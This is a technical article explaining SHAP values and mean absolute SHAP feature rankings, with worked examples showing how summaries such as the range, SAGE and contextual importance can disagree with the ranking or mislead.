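# SHAP values as feature importance: what the magnitude measures and what the sign does not say

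## What a SHAP value measures

SHAP explains single predictions of a machine-learning model. For each prediction, it gives every input a signed number, and these numbers add up to the difference between that prediction and the model's average output. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the name, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, but the underlying idea is older and comes from game theory. According to Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, SHAP is by far the most widely used method for generating explanations in the sciences, with uses in biology, medicine, physics and several other fields.

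A model here is a function that takes the values of some features (input variables such as income or age) and returns a number. Suppose a model takes a loan applicant's income and debt and returns a probability of approval. It returns 0.80 for one applicant, and its average over past applicants, called the baseline, is 0.30. SHAP splits the 0.50 difference from the baseline into one share for income and one for debt. Each share is that feature's SHAP value, which is one kind of attribution (any number that expresses a feature's part in a model output).

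### Dividing a joint gain

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley published the rule for the division in 1953 to determine how much of a group's joint earnings is due to each member. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, gives a more readable account, which describes a player's share as their expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. If the players join one at a time in a random order, with all orders equally likely, a player's Shapley value is the average increase in the group's earnings when that player joins.

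One of Shapley's examples is a market in gloves, where a pair sells for a dollar and an odd glove is worthless. Suppose two people each hold a right glove and a third holds a left one. They can arrive in six orders. Each right-glove holder adds a dollar only by arriving second, right after the left-glove holder, which happens in one of the six orders, so each has a value of 1/6. The left-glove holder adds the dollar in the four orders where a right glove is already there, for a value of 2/3. The three values sum to the dollar the group can earn.

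The calculation needs to know how much each possible subgroup could earn alone. In the glove market those amounts are facts, but no fact determines what a two-feature model "earns" with only one feature, because the function needs both inputs to run. Somebody has to choose that value, and a good part of the dispute over SHAP is about how to choose it.

### From players to features

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, treated the feature values of a single case as the players and the change in the model's prediction as the gain. They wanted to fix a defect in earlier general methods, which hid one feature at a time and checked whether the prediction changed. The expression "1 OR 1" is true, and hiding either 1 leaves it certainly true, so a one-at-a-time method gives the absurd answer that neither value has anything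 to do with the result.

Looking at all subsets fixes this. With both values hidden, and each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected result is 3/4. With one or both values known, it is 1. Whichever value is revealed first adds 1/4 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 1/8.

Lundberg and Lee derived the same quantity in a different way. They described their earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), as an extension of Štrumbelj's method. Their 2017 paper defines a class of "additive" explanations, in which a starting value plus one number per feature approximates the model's output, and shows that six existing methods belong to it. These include LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one prediction, and DeepLIFT, which passes contributions backwards through a neural network. Lundberg and Lee proved that only the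 Shapley value, within this class, has the set of properties described below. They also provided faster ways to estimate it.

### The formula

For a model with *n* features, the SHAP value of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\Big]$$

where *N* is the set of all features and *S* runs over every subset that leaves out *i*, including the empty one.

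The value function *v* assigns to each subset *S* the output that the model is supposed to have when only the features in *S* are known. The bracketed term is the marginal contribution of feature *i*, which is the change in that output when *i* is added to *S*.

The fraction in front is a weight, equal to the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. There are |*S*|! ways to arrange the features that come before, (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ways to arrange those that come after, and *n*! orders altogether. With three features, the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the two single features and 1/3 for the pair. The weights sum to one, so a SHAP value is a weighted average of marginal contributions and has the same units as the model's output.

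Back to the loan applicant. Suppose the value function gives 0.30 when nothing is known, 0.50 when only income is known, 0.40 when only debt is known and 0.80 when both are. Two features can come in two orders:

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Debt, then income | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 0.30 | 0.20 |

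The SHAP values of 0.30 and 0.20 sum to 0.50, as they should. Income adds 0.20 if debt is not yet known and 0.40 if it is, so its SHAP value of 0.30 matches neither order. On their own, income accounts for 0.20 and debt for 0.10. The remaining 0.20 appears only when both are known, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them. Štrumbelj and Kononenko build their method from this equal split. They work out what each combination of features contributes jointly, divide that equally among the features in the combination, and then prove that the result is the Shapley value.

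The marginal contributions can also differ in sign. For a small user study, Lundberg and Lee invented a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both symptoms, measured from a baseline of no symptoms, fever adds 5 when it comes first and subtracts 3 when it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average of these two contributions, 1, and a reader who sees only that value can't recover the 5 and the −3.

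Exact calculation gets expensive fast, because *n* features have 2ⁿ subsets. Twenty features already mean over a million. Štrumbelj and Kononenko replaced the full sum with sampling, and their recipe is probably the most concrete description of what the number measures:

1. Pick a random order of the features and a random other case.
2. Build a hybrid case that has the applicant's own values for feature *i* and everything before it in the order, and the other case's values for the rest.
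3. Build a second hybrid that differs from the first only in taking feature *i* from the other case as well.
4. Run the model on both and subtract the second output from the first.

The average of many such differences approximates the SHAP value. In the worst case, it takes about 65,000 samples per feature to get 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the true value, though far fewer are usually enough for real models. Later algorithms reduce the computation in other ways. Kernel SHAP, for instance, gets every feature's SHAP value from one weighted regression.

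### What it means for a feature to be unknown

Step 1 of the recipe does not specify where the "other case" comes from. Štrumbelj and Kononenko gave every possible feature value the same probability. Practitioners now mostly use one of two other rules.

The interventional value function fixes the known features at the applicant's values and fills in the unknown ones from the background data, without regard to what is known:

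$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

Here *f* is the model, *x*<sub>S</sub> stands for the applicant's values of the known features, and the expectation is an average over the background values of the other features. The 0.50 for "only income known" is the average of the model's outputs after replacing every past applicant's income with this applicant's and leaving their debts unchanged.

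The conditional value function (also "observational" in the literature) draws the unknown features from their distribution given the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Now the average runs only over debts that people with this income tend to have.

If the features are independent, the two rules agree. Otherwise they generally do not, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods. For example, suppose a model returns income, measured in standard deviations from the mean, and ignores debt. Income and debt are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, and the applicant is one standard deviation above the mean on both. Interventional SHAP assigns 1 to income and 0 to debt. Under conditional SHAP, knowing only the debt raises the expected income from 0 to 0.8, so debt adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing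 if it comes second. Averaging the two orders gives 0.4 for debt and 0.6 for income, even though the model does not use debt.

The same thing happens with real data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict death within five years from a US health survey of 25,535 people. They gave it age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. When they computed attributions that included body mass index, interventional SHAP gave it zero. Conditional SHAP gave it some of the importance, and the importance of the other features fell.

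Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP values depends on what the attribution is for, and they offer one experiment in favour of each. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending site LendingClub and let hypothetical applicants lower their predicted risk of default by setting up to ten of their highest-ranked features to the average. The interventional ranking lowered the risk much more than the conditional one. This is weak evidence, because in a linear model a feature's interventional SHAP value is the amount by which the model's output falls when that feature is set to its average, so the interventional ranking was almost certain to do better. The second experiment is more informative. They took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and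 fitted a sparse linear model. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40, because a sparse model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and conditional SHAP spreads the credit to the others.

So interventional SHAP describes how the function uses its inputs, while conditional SHAP also reflects the statistical dependence between those inputs. Both have drawbacks. The interventional rule runs the model on combinations that may never occur, such as a very high income with a debt typical of the poorest applicants. The conditional rule needs the distribution of every group of features given every other, which is hard to estimate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give this difficulty as the reason the interventional version is more common in practice. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, works on the conditional version but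 still calls the choice "not a settled matter" because the two versions target different quantities.

Some of the confusion comes from the paper that introduced SHAP values. Lundberg and Lee define them with conditional expectations, then assume that the features are independent to make the values computable. That assumption turns the conditional rule into the interventional one. "SHAP values" reported without further detail could therefore follow either rule.

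### The axioms

The standard argument for the Shapley value is that no other rule satisfies a short list of reasonable requirements. The one that matters most for reading a SHAP plot is efficiency: the attributions sum to the output minus the baseline. Written out,

$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(X)] + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_n$$

Revealing the features one at a time, in any order, moves the output from its value with no features known to its value with all of them known, so the steps sum to the full difference. Because this is true in every order, it is also true of the average over orders. The interventional and conditional value functions both start at the mean output and end at *f*(*x*), so the two versions of SHAP always divide the same total and differ only in how they divide it.

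For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of a feature is its coefficient times the distance of its value from the mean. (In stating this result, Lundberg and Lee give the model's intercept as the starting value. That is a slip. The sum only comes out right with the mean output.)

The other axioms are simpler:

- **Symmetry:** two features that make the same difference to every subset get the same attribution.
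- **Dummy:** a feature that changes the value of no subset gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if one game is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. For a model that adds up the outputs of many small trees, the SHAP values of the trees add up as well.

Lundberg and Lee start from a different list of properties and arrive at the same values. Their "local accuracy" is efficiency, and "missingness" means that an absent feature gets an attribution of zero. "Consistency" means that if a model changes so that a feature's marginal contributions stay the same or grow, the feature's attribution does not fall.

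These theorems are valid, but they take the value function as given and don't determine which one to use. For example, body mass index never affects the mortality model's output, yet conditional SHAP gives it a nonzero value. This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because the axiom concerns changes in *v*, and knowing someone's body mass index changes the conditional expectation. Efficiency is also weaker evidence for a set of attributions than it seems, because 0.45 for income and 0.05 for debt would also add up to 0.50.

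### Probability and log-odds

The loan example used probabilities, but many classifiers compute internally in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability *p* divided by 1 − *p*, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 0.50 corresponds to log-odds of 0, a probability of 0.80 to about 1.39, and a probability of 0.30 to about −0.85.

Log-odds suit additive explanations because they have no upper or lower bound and logistic regression is exactly linear in them, but they are harder to interpret than probabilities. A SHAP value of 1 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting point. It raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but 0.95 only to 0.98. The magnitude of a SHAP value therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the output scale. Both the scale and the baseline also matter for its sign.

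### Size, sign and rank

People read a SHAP result for its size, sign or rank. In the loan example, income accounts for 0.30 (size), its SHAP value is positive (sign), and it comes before debt (rank). Štrumbelj and Kononenko already interpreted size and sign separately. For them, a larger contribution means a larger influence on the prediction, and a positive one means that the feature value helps increase the model's output.

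*Explaining ML predictions with SHAP* (Basu, 2025) is a Python tutorial that uses a model predicting whether a bank's customers will take out a term deposit. The main plot lists the features by their mean absolute SHAP value, which is the average size of each feature's SHAP values over many customers, ignoring sign. Basu reads a positive value as a push "towards the positive class", here a yes, and a negative one as a push towards no.

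The size of a SHAP value measures the average difference a feature makes to one particular value function, taken over the orders in which features can be added. The individual differences may never occur on their own. We need evidence to tell whether averaging these sizes over many cases identifies the features a model depends on.

The second question is whether the sign is a reason. Saying that a feature counts in favour of a class makes a claim about support, which doesn't follow from the arithmetical fact that the feature raises the output above a baseline. The literature began to treat the two as the same early on. Štrumbelj and Kononenko discuss an artificial problem in which a case belongs to class 1 if its first two features are equal or if its fifth feature is 1. They report that a value of 2 for the fifth feature "speaks against class 1". In a sense it does, since it rules out one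 of the two ways to belong to that class. But if the first two features are equal, the case belongs to class 1 whatever the fifth one is, and it is not obvious what the 2 is then a reason for.

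## Ranking features by mean absolute SHAP value

A SHAP value describes one prediction, but most analysts want to know which features matter to the model as a whole. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, proposed what has become the usual way to find out:

1. Compute SHAP values for many cases. This gives a table with one row per case and one column per feature.
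2. Drop the minus signs.
3. Average each column.
4. Sort the features by their averages, largest first.

For feature *i* and *N* cases, the average is

$$I_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big|\phi_i^{(j)}\big|$$

where the term inside the bars is the SHAP value of feature *i* in case *j*. If income scores 0.12 in the loan model, its share of the distance between an applicant's prediction and the baseline is 12 percentage points on average, in one direction or the other.

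The SHAP software package ranks features by mean absolute SHAP value by default, and the documentation for its bar plot defines global importance as this average. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that scientists tend to aggregate the attributions of single predictions even though measures designed for global importance exist.

### Why the signs have to go

Suppose income contributes +0.30 to one applicant's approval probability and −0.30 to another's. The signed average is zero, which makes income look irrelevant even though it moved each prediction by 0.30.

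If the cases being explained are also the background data, the signed SHAP values of every feature average to exactly zero in every model. With conditional SHAP, learning a feature's value raises the expected output for some people and lowers it for others, and these changes cancel over the whole population. With interventional SHAP, the average change in output from adding a feature in any given order is the exact negative of the average change in the reverse order, so the average over all orders is zero. A signed average therefore can't rank the features, and the analyst has to use absolute values, squares or something similar.

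Taking absolute values removes the direction of each contribution, so you can't tell from a high rank whether a feature tends to raise or lower the output. Averaging then hides how the magnitudes vary across predictions. A feature that moves every prediction by 0.1 gets the same score as one that moves a tenth of them by 1 and doesn't change the rest.

*Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) trained three models (logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees), averaged each feature's absolute SHAP values over held-out test data, and combined the results into a consensus ranking. Combining ranks is safer than combining the averages because models' outputs can be on different scales, but switching one model's output from log-odds to probability can still change the ranks.

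The same study had extra columns recording which values were missing, and merged each one's SHAP contribution with that of its parent feature. One way to do this is to add the two signed values for each case and then average the absolute values of the sums, which lets opposite contributions offset each other. The other is to add the two columns' mean absolute values, which allows no offsetting and so gives a total at least as large. The choice of method can move a feature up or down a few places in the ranking without any change to the model.

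According to *φ-Table* (2025), SHAP results are still commonly presented as a ranking by magnitude, with no statistical summary of direction or uncertainty. One exception is the clinical study *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment*, which used 500 resamples to put 95% bootstrap intervals around its ten highest mean absolute SHAP values.

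### The original argument for the average

Lundberg, Erion and Lee used an example to criticize the older importance measures for tree-based models. A risk score is 80 for patients with both a fever and a cough and 0 for everyone else, with a quarter of the patients having each combination of the two symptoms. Adding 10 points for anyone with a cough makes cough matter more than it did before, and more than fever.

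The "gain" measure credits a feature with the reduction in error from the tree's splits on it. In the first model, cough gets 800 of the 1,200 units of squared error. In the second it gets only 625 of 1,425, less than fever, because the tree now splits on cough first and the later split on fever produces the larger reduction. Counting splits fails in the same way. Mean absolute SHAP values do not have this problem. They are 20 for both features in the first model, and 25 for cough and 20 for fever in the second.

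This is a good argument against gain, but not for SHAP in particular. Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much the model's error rises, also ranks cough first. The consistency theorem behind the argument concerns the signed SHAP value of a single prediction. It doesn't automatically apply to an average of absolute values, and when features interact, a model can come to depend more on a feature without any increase in that average.

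### Effect size times spread

A simple case shows what the average measures. Suppose the model's output is a sum of separate contributions from each feature, and one feature contributes *b* times its value. Its interventional SHAP value is *b* times its distance from the mean, so its importance is |*b*| times the average size of that distance. For a normally distributed feature with standard deviation σ, this comes to

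$$I = |b|\,\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80\,|b|\,\sigma$$

For a yes-or-no feature with effect *b*, let *p* be its prevalence (the share of people who have it). Those people get a SHAP value of *b*(1 − *p*), and everyone else gets −*bp*. Hence

$$I = p\,|b|(1-p) + (1-p)\,|b|\,p = 2\,|b|\,p\,(1-p)$$

In both formulas, importance is the size of the effect times a measure of how much the feature varies. Multiplying by the variation makes features comparable, because it converts an effect per euro of income and an effect per year of age into the same units, those of the output. But it also makes the score depend on the population as well as the model. If a bank starts to attract applicants with very similar incomes, income will fall in the ranking even though the model hasn't changed.

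Ranking by mean absolute SHAP value tends to place rare features low, even when they have large effects on the few cases where they occur. Suppose a model predicts days in hospital from two unrelated yes-or-no features. A complication that affects 1% of patients and adds 5 days to the prediction would rank below a condition that affects half of them and adds 0.4 days.

| Summary of the SHAP values, in days | Complication (adds 5, prevalence 1%) | Condition (adds 0.4, prevalence 50%) |
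|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | 0.099 | 0.20 |
| Root mean square | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Maximum absolute value | 4.95 | 0.20 |

The condition ranks first by mean absolute value, by a factor of two. The root mean square (square the values, average them, take the square root) and the maximum both reverse the order. A feature with 1% prevalence must have an effect about 25 times as large as one with 50% prevalence to get the same mean absolute value.

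No patient has a SHAP value close to the mean absolute value of 0.099. Half of that mean comes from the 1% of patients who have the complication, and the other half from the 99% who don't, each of whom has a SHAP value of −0.05.

Both orders are valid. The condition accounts for more of the typical distance between a prediction and the baseline, while the complication matters far more for the few people who have it. But a low rank is poor evidence that a feature is harmless or dispensable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that a model may still use a feature whose average is exactly zero.

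### Choosing another summary

Ranking features by mean absolute SHAP value can understate effects that are large but rare. A 2018 paper by the inventors of the ranking gives an example from a survival model trained on 9,932 people from NHANES I, a US health survey. Age was the most important risk factor for death, while high blood pressure had a large effect only for a minority. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) warns explicitly that a bar chart conflates the size of an effect with its prevalence. In its mortality model, fitted to 14,407 people and 79 features, many medical measurements had rare but large effects. A University of Washington news item about the work gives the example of high blood protein, a risk factor with low global importance that is extremely important for some individuals.

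Their remedy was the beeswarm plot, which draws one dot per person for each feature, so that rare large effects are visible as outlying dots. By default, the plot orders features by mean absolute SHAP value. According to the documentation of SHAP's *beeswarm plot*, this favours broad average impact over rare but large impacts, and users can order by the maximum instead. Because the plot shows only ten features by default, it can omit the rare risk factors it was meant to reveal.

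Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, looked at what the choice of summary does in practice. They compared the mean absolute value with three others:

- **Range:** the highest SHAP value of the feature minus the lowest, with signs kept.
- **Typical range:** the same, but from the 5th to the 95th percentile.
- **Frequency in the top three:** the share of cases in which the feature has one of the three largest absolute SHAP values.

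The first model predicted whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, using the Adult dataset from the 1994 US census. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute SHAP value but second by range, because a few people had unusually high losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value, at 0.73, but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week had a much lower mean, 0.43, but was in the top three for 34%. In the second model, a survival model trained on NHANES data, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white count also ranked highly by typical range, so the effect of the red count may be due to outliers.

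These alternatives disagree with each other as well as with the mean. In the hospital example, the complication has a range of 5 days but a typical range of zero, because the 5th and 95th percentiles both fall among patients who don't have it. An analyst looking for data errors would want the range, while one looking for sizeable subgroups might prefer the typical range.

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), a study of models that score the answers of AI systems, reports several summaries. One is the harmonic mean of a feature's ranks across cases, which strongly favours features that sometimes come first. A feature that ranks first in half the cases and twentieth in the other half has a mean rank of 10.5 but a harmonic mean rank of about 1.9.

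In 2020, Okeson and colleagues also interviewed ten machine-learning developers, nine of whom had used SHAP. The interviews weren't about global rankings, but all ten said they used the mean-absolute ranking somewhere in their work to check that a model relied on reasonable features, decide what to examine next, or explain the model to colleagues. But one called the ranking of importance a "somewhat arbitrary way to do things", and some pointed out that it fails for rare features with large effects.

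Seven of the ten participants returned for a second study. Each got a notebook with the standard ranking and plots of individual features, and described what the model had learned and how they would debug it. They then answered the same questions using all four rankings. Five used disagreements between the rankings as a lead or a first step in debugging. One worked out that outliers had raised capital gain's position in the standard ranking. Another looked into a feature from the top-three ranking and found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is hardly possible in a living person.

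Most participants became less sure of their first answers. One said the extra rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals on how important each feature is". Okeson and colleagues wanted this result, and it is probably good, but the study is small, everyone saw the standard ranking first, and nobody measured whether participants ended up with a more accurate picture of the model. Participants had also been overconfident even though the first notebook included a beeswarm plot, which contained information about rare effects. Several participants doubted that they would have time to compare four rankings in ordinary work.

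### Cancellation inside a single SHAP value

All of these summaries start from finished SHAP values. If the model has interactions, some information can disappear before that point. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, give the example

$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$$

where both features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.3. The interventional SHAP value of the first feature works out as

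$$\phi_1 = x_1 + x_1x_2 - 0.3$$

For a person with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = −0.7, the SHAP value of *x*₁ is 1 − 0.7 − 0.3 = 0. Yet setting *x*₁ to its mean would change the model's output for this person from −1.1 to −0.7.

Hiabu and colleagues explain the zero by splitting the model into main effects, which each depend on one feature, and interactions, which depend on several. A feature's SHAP value is its main effect plus an equal share of every interaction that involves it. For this person, the main effect is +0.4 and the feature's half of the interaction is −0.4, so the SHAP value is zero.

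Averaging absolute values over many people can't undo this cancellation, because it happens within each SHAP value before the absolute value is taken. In a simpler version of the model, *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 2*x*₁*x*₂, both features are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature's SHAP value is then *x*₁(1 + *x*₂), which is 2 or −2 for half the population and 0 for the other half, so its mean absolute value is 1. Without the interaction, the SHAP value is 1 or −1 for everyone, and the mean absolute value is still 1. The interaction therefore adds nothing to either feature's score, even though it has the largest coefficient in the model.

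Hiabu and colleagues suggest instead taking the absolute value of each main effect and each share of an interaction before adding them up. In the example, this gives 2 with the interaction and 1 without it. They also suggest reporting the components separately, since a single bar can't show whether a feature's importance comes from its main effect or its interactions. In data on bicycle rentals, whether it is a working day has no main effect but interacts strongly with the hour, because people rent bikes at commuting times on working days.

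Under this proposal, the number of components doubles with every added feature, so the full calculation is practical only for models whose interactions involve few features at a time, such as sums of shallow trees. The paper also concedes that no theoretical constraint directly motivates its measure. Lundberg, Erion and Lee had offered a partial solution in 2018, SHAP interaction values, which separate a feature's main effect from its interactions with each other feature but do not cover interactions among three or more features.

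### Is the size of an influence an importance?

Främling (2023), in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, makes a more basic objection, that the procedure averages the wrong quantity. In decision theory, a feature's importance is how much the outcome can change when the feature changes. A SHAP value is an influence, which compares the feature's present value with a baseline. Främling doubts that averaging influences gives a feature's importance.

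A student's average grade shows the difference between importance and influence. A course's importance is its share of the credits, while its influence depends on how the student compares with other students. Suppose every student gets 80% in a course worth half the credits. No course counts for more, but every SHAP value for this one is zero, so its mean absolute SHAP value is also zero.

Främling's alternative, contextual importance, is part of a method that dates back to 1992, according to *Contextual Importance and Utility in Python* (2024). To compute it, keep all the other features at the case's own values, move the feature of interest through its possible range, and see how far the output moves:

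$$\omega_i(x) = \frac{\max_i f - \min_i f}{\text{MAX} - \text{MIN}}$$

The ratio divides the range of outputs from varying feature *i* alone by the range from varying all features. A second number, contextual utility, measures where the current output falls between the worst and best outputs that changing the feature could produce. Someone turned down for a loan could use the two numbers to see which feature has the most room to improve the result.

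Contextual importance and SHAP values differ most for cases with average feature values. Främling tested the function 0.4*x*₁ + 0.3*x*₂ + 0.2*x*₃ + 0.1*x*₄ on a case with every feature at its mean of 0.5. The contextual importances were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The SHAP values were all zero apart from sampling error, which flipped their signs from one run to the next. *Do intermediate feature coalitions aid explainability of black-box models?* (2023) describes this as a general challenge for influence-based methods, which give small attributions to features with average values even when those features are important.

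This is a sound objection to reading one person's SHAP value as an importance. It's weaker against the global ranking, which averages over everybody, not just average people. In Främling's test, the mean absolute SHAP values, rescaled to sum to one, also came out as 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. But that test couldn't have separated the two measures, because all four features had the same distribution, which made effect times spread proportional to effect.

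Real data are more informative. On the Titanic passenger list, gender gets 48% of the total by mean absolute SHAP value and 24% by contextual importance. Främling writes that all the methods agree on the order of the features, but the reported figures have ticket class slightly ahead of gender under contextual importance. On the Adult data the gap is wide:

| Feature | Share by mean absolute SHAP | Share by contextual importance |
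|---|---|---|
| Marital status | 22.7% | 10.4% |
| Education | 17.8% | 12.0% |
| Capital gain | 14.0% | 29.9% |
| Capital loss | 5.0% | 17.2% |

Capital loss ranks seventh by the first measure and second by the other. Okeson and colleagues found a similar jump on the same dataset, from eighth to second, when they replaced the mean absolute value with the range. The jumps are similar because, when a model is a sum of separate contributions, the range of a feature's SHAP values equals how far that feature can move the output, which is the numerator of contextual importance. Much of the dispute between importance and influence is therefore about whether to summarise a feature's SHAP values by their range or by their mean absolute value.

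Because the method uses the extremes, a single unusual value in the training data can set the range, regardless of how many people are near it. Moving one feature to its limit while holding the others fixed can also produce combinations that never occur, as Främling acknowledges (interventional SHAP has the same weakness). Changing one feature at a time also brings back the problem that Štrumbelj and Kononenko set out to fix. For example, both inputs of "1 OR 1" have a contextual importance of zero. The method can vary several features together, but then someone has to choose which ones.

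It seems best to choose the measure according to the question. An applicant who wants to know what could change a decision needs something like contextual importance. A bank that wants to know which features account for the differences between its applicants' predictions needs something like the mean absolute SHAP value. On that second measure, a course worth half the credits should get zero if every student received the same grade in it, because it accounts for none of the differences between students.

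### Importance as predictive performance

Neither measure takes any account of whether the predictions are correct. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define importance through accuracy instead. Their method, SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), applies the Shapley formula to a different game:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\big]$$

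*Y* is the true outcome, ℓ is the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction), and *f*<sub>S</sub> is the model's expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The first term is the average loss from always predicting the mean. The model's total improvement over that baseline is therefore divided among the features.

SAGE values keep their signs, which are positive when a feature reduces the model's error and negative when it increases the error. Each SAGE value is the average, over all cases, of a SHAP value computed for the reduction in loss instead of the model's output.

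The difference matters most when a model has learned something false. Suppose the outcome is *x*₁ plus random noise, and the model predicts *x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂, where *x*₂ is unrelated to the outcome. The features are independent and normal, each with standard deviation 1. Their mean absolute SHAP values are 0.80 and 0.40, which makes *x*₂ look half as important as *x*₁. With squared error as the loss, their SAGE values are 1 and −0.25. Both results are correct, because the model does respond to *x*₂ and would predict more accurately if it didn't.

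SAGE can also reverse the order in which mean absolute SHAP ranks two useful features. If the hospital model is correct and the loss is squared error, a feature's SAGE value is the square of its root mean square in the earlier table. This is about 0.25 for the rare complication and 0.04 for the common condition. The complication's SAGE value is more than six times as large, even though its mean absolute SHAP value is half as large, because squared error penalises large errors heavily.

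In 2019, Lundberg and colleagues used SHAP values of the loss to monitor a model that predicts how long surgical procedures take. As a test, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through the data. The swap didn't visibly change the model's overall error, but a plot of room 6's contribution to the error clearly showed when the swap began. Using the same kind of plot for general anaesthesia, they found a real, previously unnoticed fault in the hospital's electronic records.

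To test SAGE, Covert and colleagues retrained models on several thousand subsets of features for each of five datasets and checked whether the summed importance of a subset predicted how well its model performed. SAGE had the highest correlation on three datasets and came close on the other two, but its lead was often tiny. On bank marketing data, its correlation was 0.994, against 0.992 for permutation importance, which is much simpler. The comparison left out mean absolute SHAP values. Covert and colleagues classify that measure as unrelated to performance, which is true by definition, but they didn't test how much worse it is at picking useful features.

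Computing SAGE values requires the true outcomes, whereas anyone who can run the model can compute mean absolute SHAP values. SAGE is also unsuitable for some audits. If a lender's model uses a feature that it shouldn't, such as an applicant's ethnicity, the auditor needs to know how much that feature changes the predictions. A SAGE value near zero would mean only that using the feature hardly affects accuracy.

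## When magnitude misstates which features a prediction depends on

An auditor can't conclude that a lender's model ignores ethnicity just because that feature's mean absolute SHAP value is zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed functions in which one feature's interventional SHAP value is zero for every case that can occur, even though changing the feature changes the output. A separate line of criticism, mostly by Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and Olivier Létoffé, shows that a feature which determines a single prediction by itself can get a SHAP value of zero, while features that make no difference to that prediction get larger ones.

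### Zero for every real case

In the main example from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the two features are coordinates in a plane and all the data lie on a ring. Some points on the ring have the same second coordinate but different first coordinates, and the function gives them different outputs. The function therefore depends on the first feature, yet that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring.

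Interventional SHAP also runs the model on points off the ring, in the hole and the corners. No data constrain the output there, so it can take whatever values make the marginal contributions cancel. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found such values with a linear program. A SHAP value is a weighted sum of model outputs, so requiring it to be zero at every point on the ring gives a list of linear equations. Subject to those equations, the program maximizes the difference in the function's output between two points with the same second coordinate.

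A smaller example can be checked by hand. Suppose a model uses a parcel's destination and means of transport to predict how many days late it will arrive. Parcels to the north and the south always go by road, and parcels to an island always go by sea. Each destination receives a third of the parcels.

| Destination | Transport | Share of orders | Predicted delay | SHAP value of destination | SHAP value of transport |
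|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Road | 1/3 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| South | Road | 1/3 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Island | Sea | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| North | Sea | none | −5 | −3 | −2 |
| South | Sea | none | +5 | +3 | +2 |
| Island | Road | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a parcel sent north by road, adding the destination first moves the expected delay from 0 to −1, because the calculation combines "north" with road two-thirds of the time (+1) and with sea one-third of the time (−5). If transport is added first, the expected delay stays at 0, and adding the destination then raises it to +1. The destination's SHAP value is the average of these two changes, −1 and +1, which is zero.

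Transport gets a SHAP value of +1 for one road parcel and −1 for another, while destination gets 0 for both, although the two parcels differ only in destination. A firm that trusted this ranking and dropped destination could do no better than predict 0 for every parcel.

Conditional SHAP avoids the problem here because it never runs the model on a northern parcel that goes by sea. Its values for destination are +1, −1 and 0, and its values for transport are all 0. But conditional SHAP can give nonzero values to features that the model doesn't use, as it did with the mortality model, so switching to it can introduce a different error.

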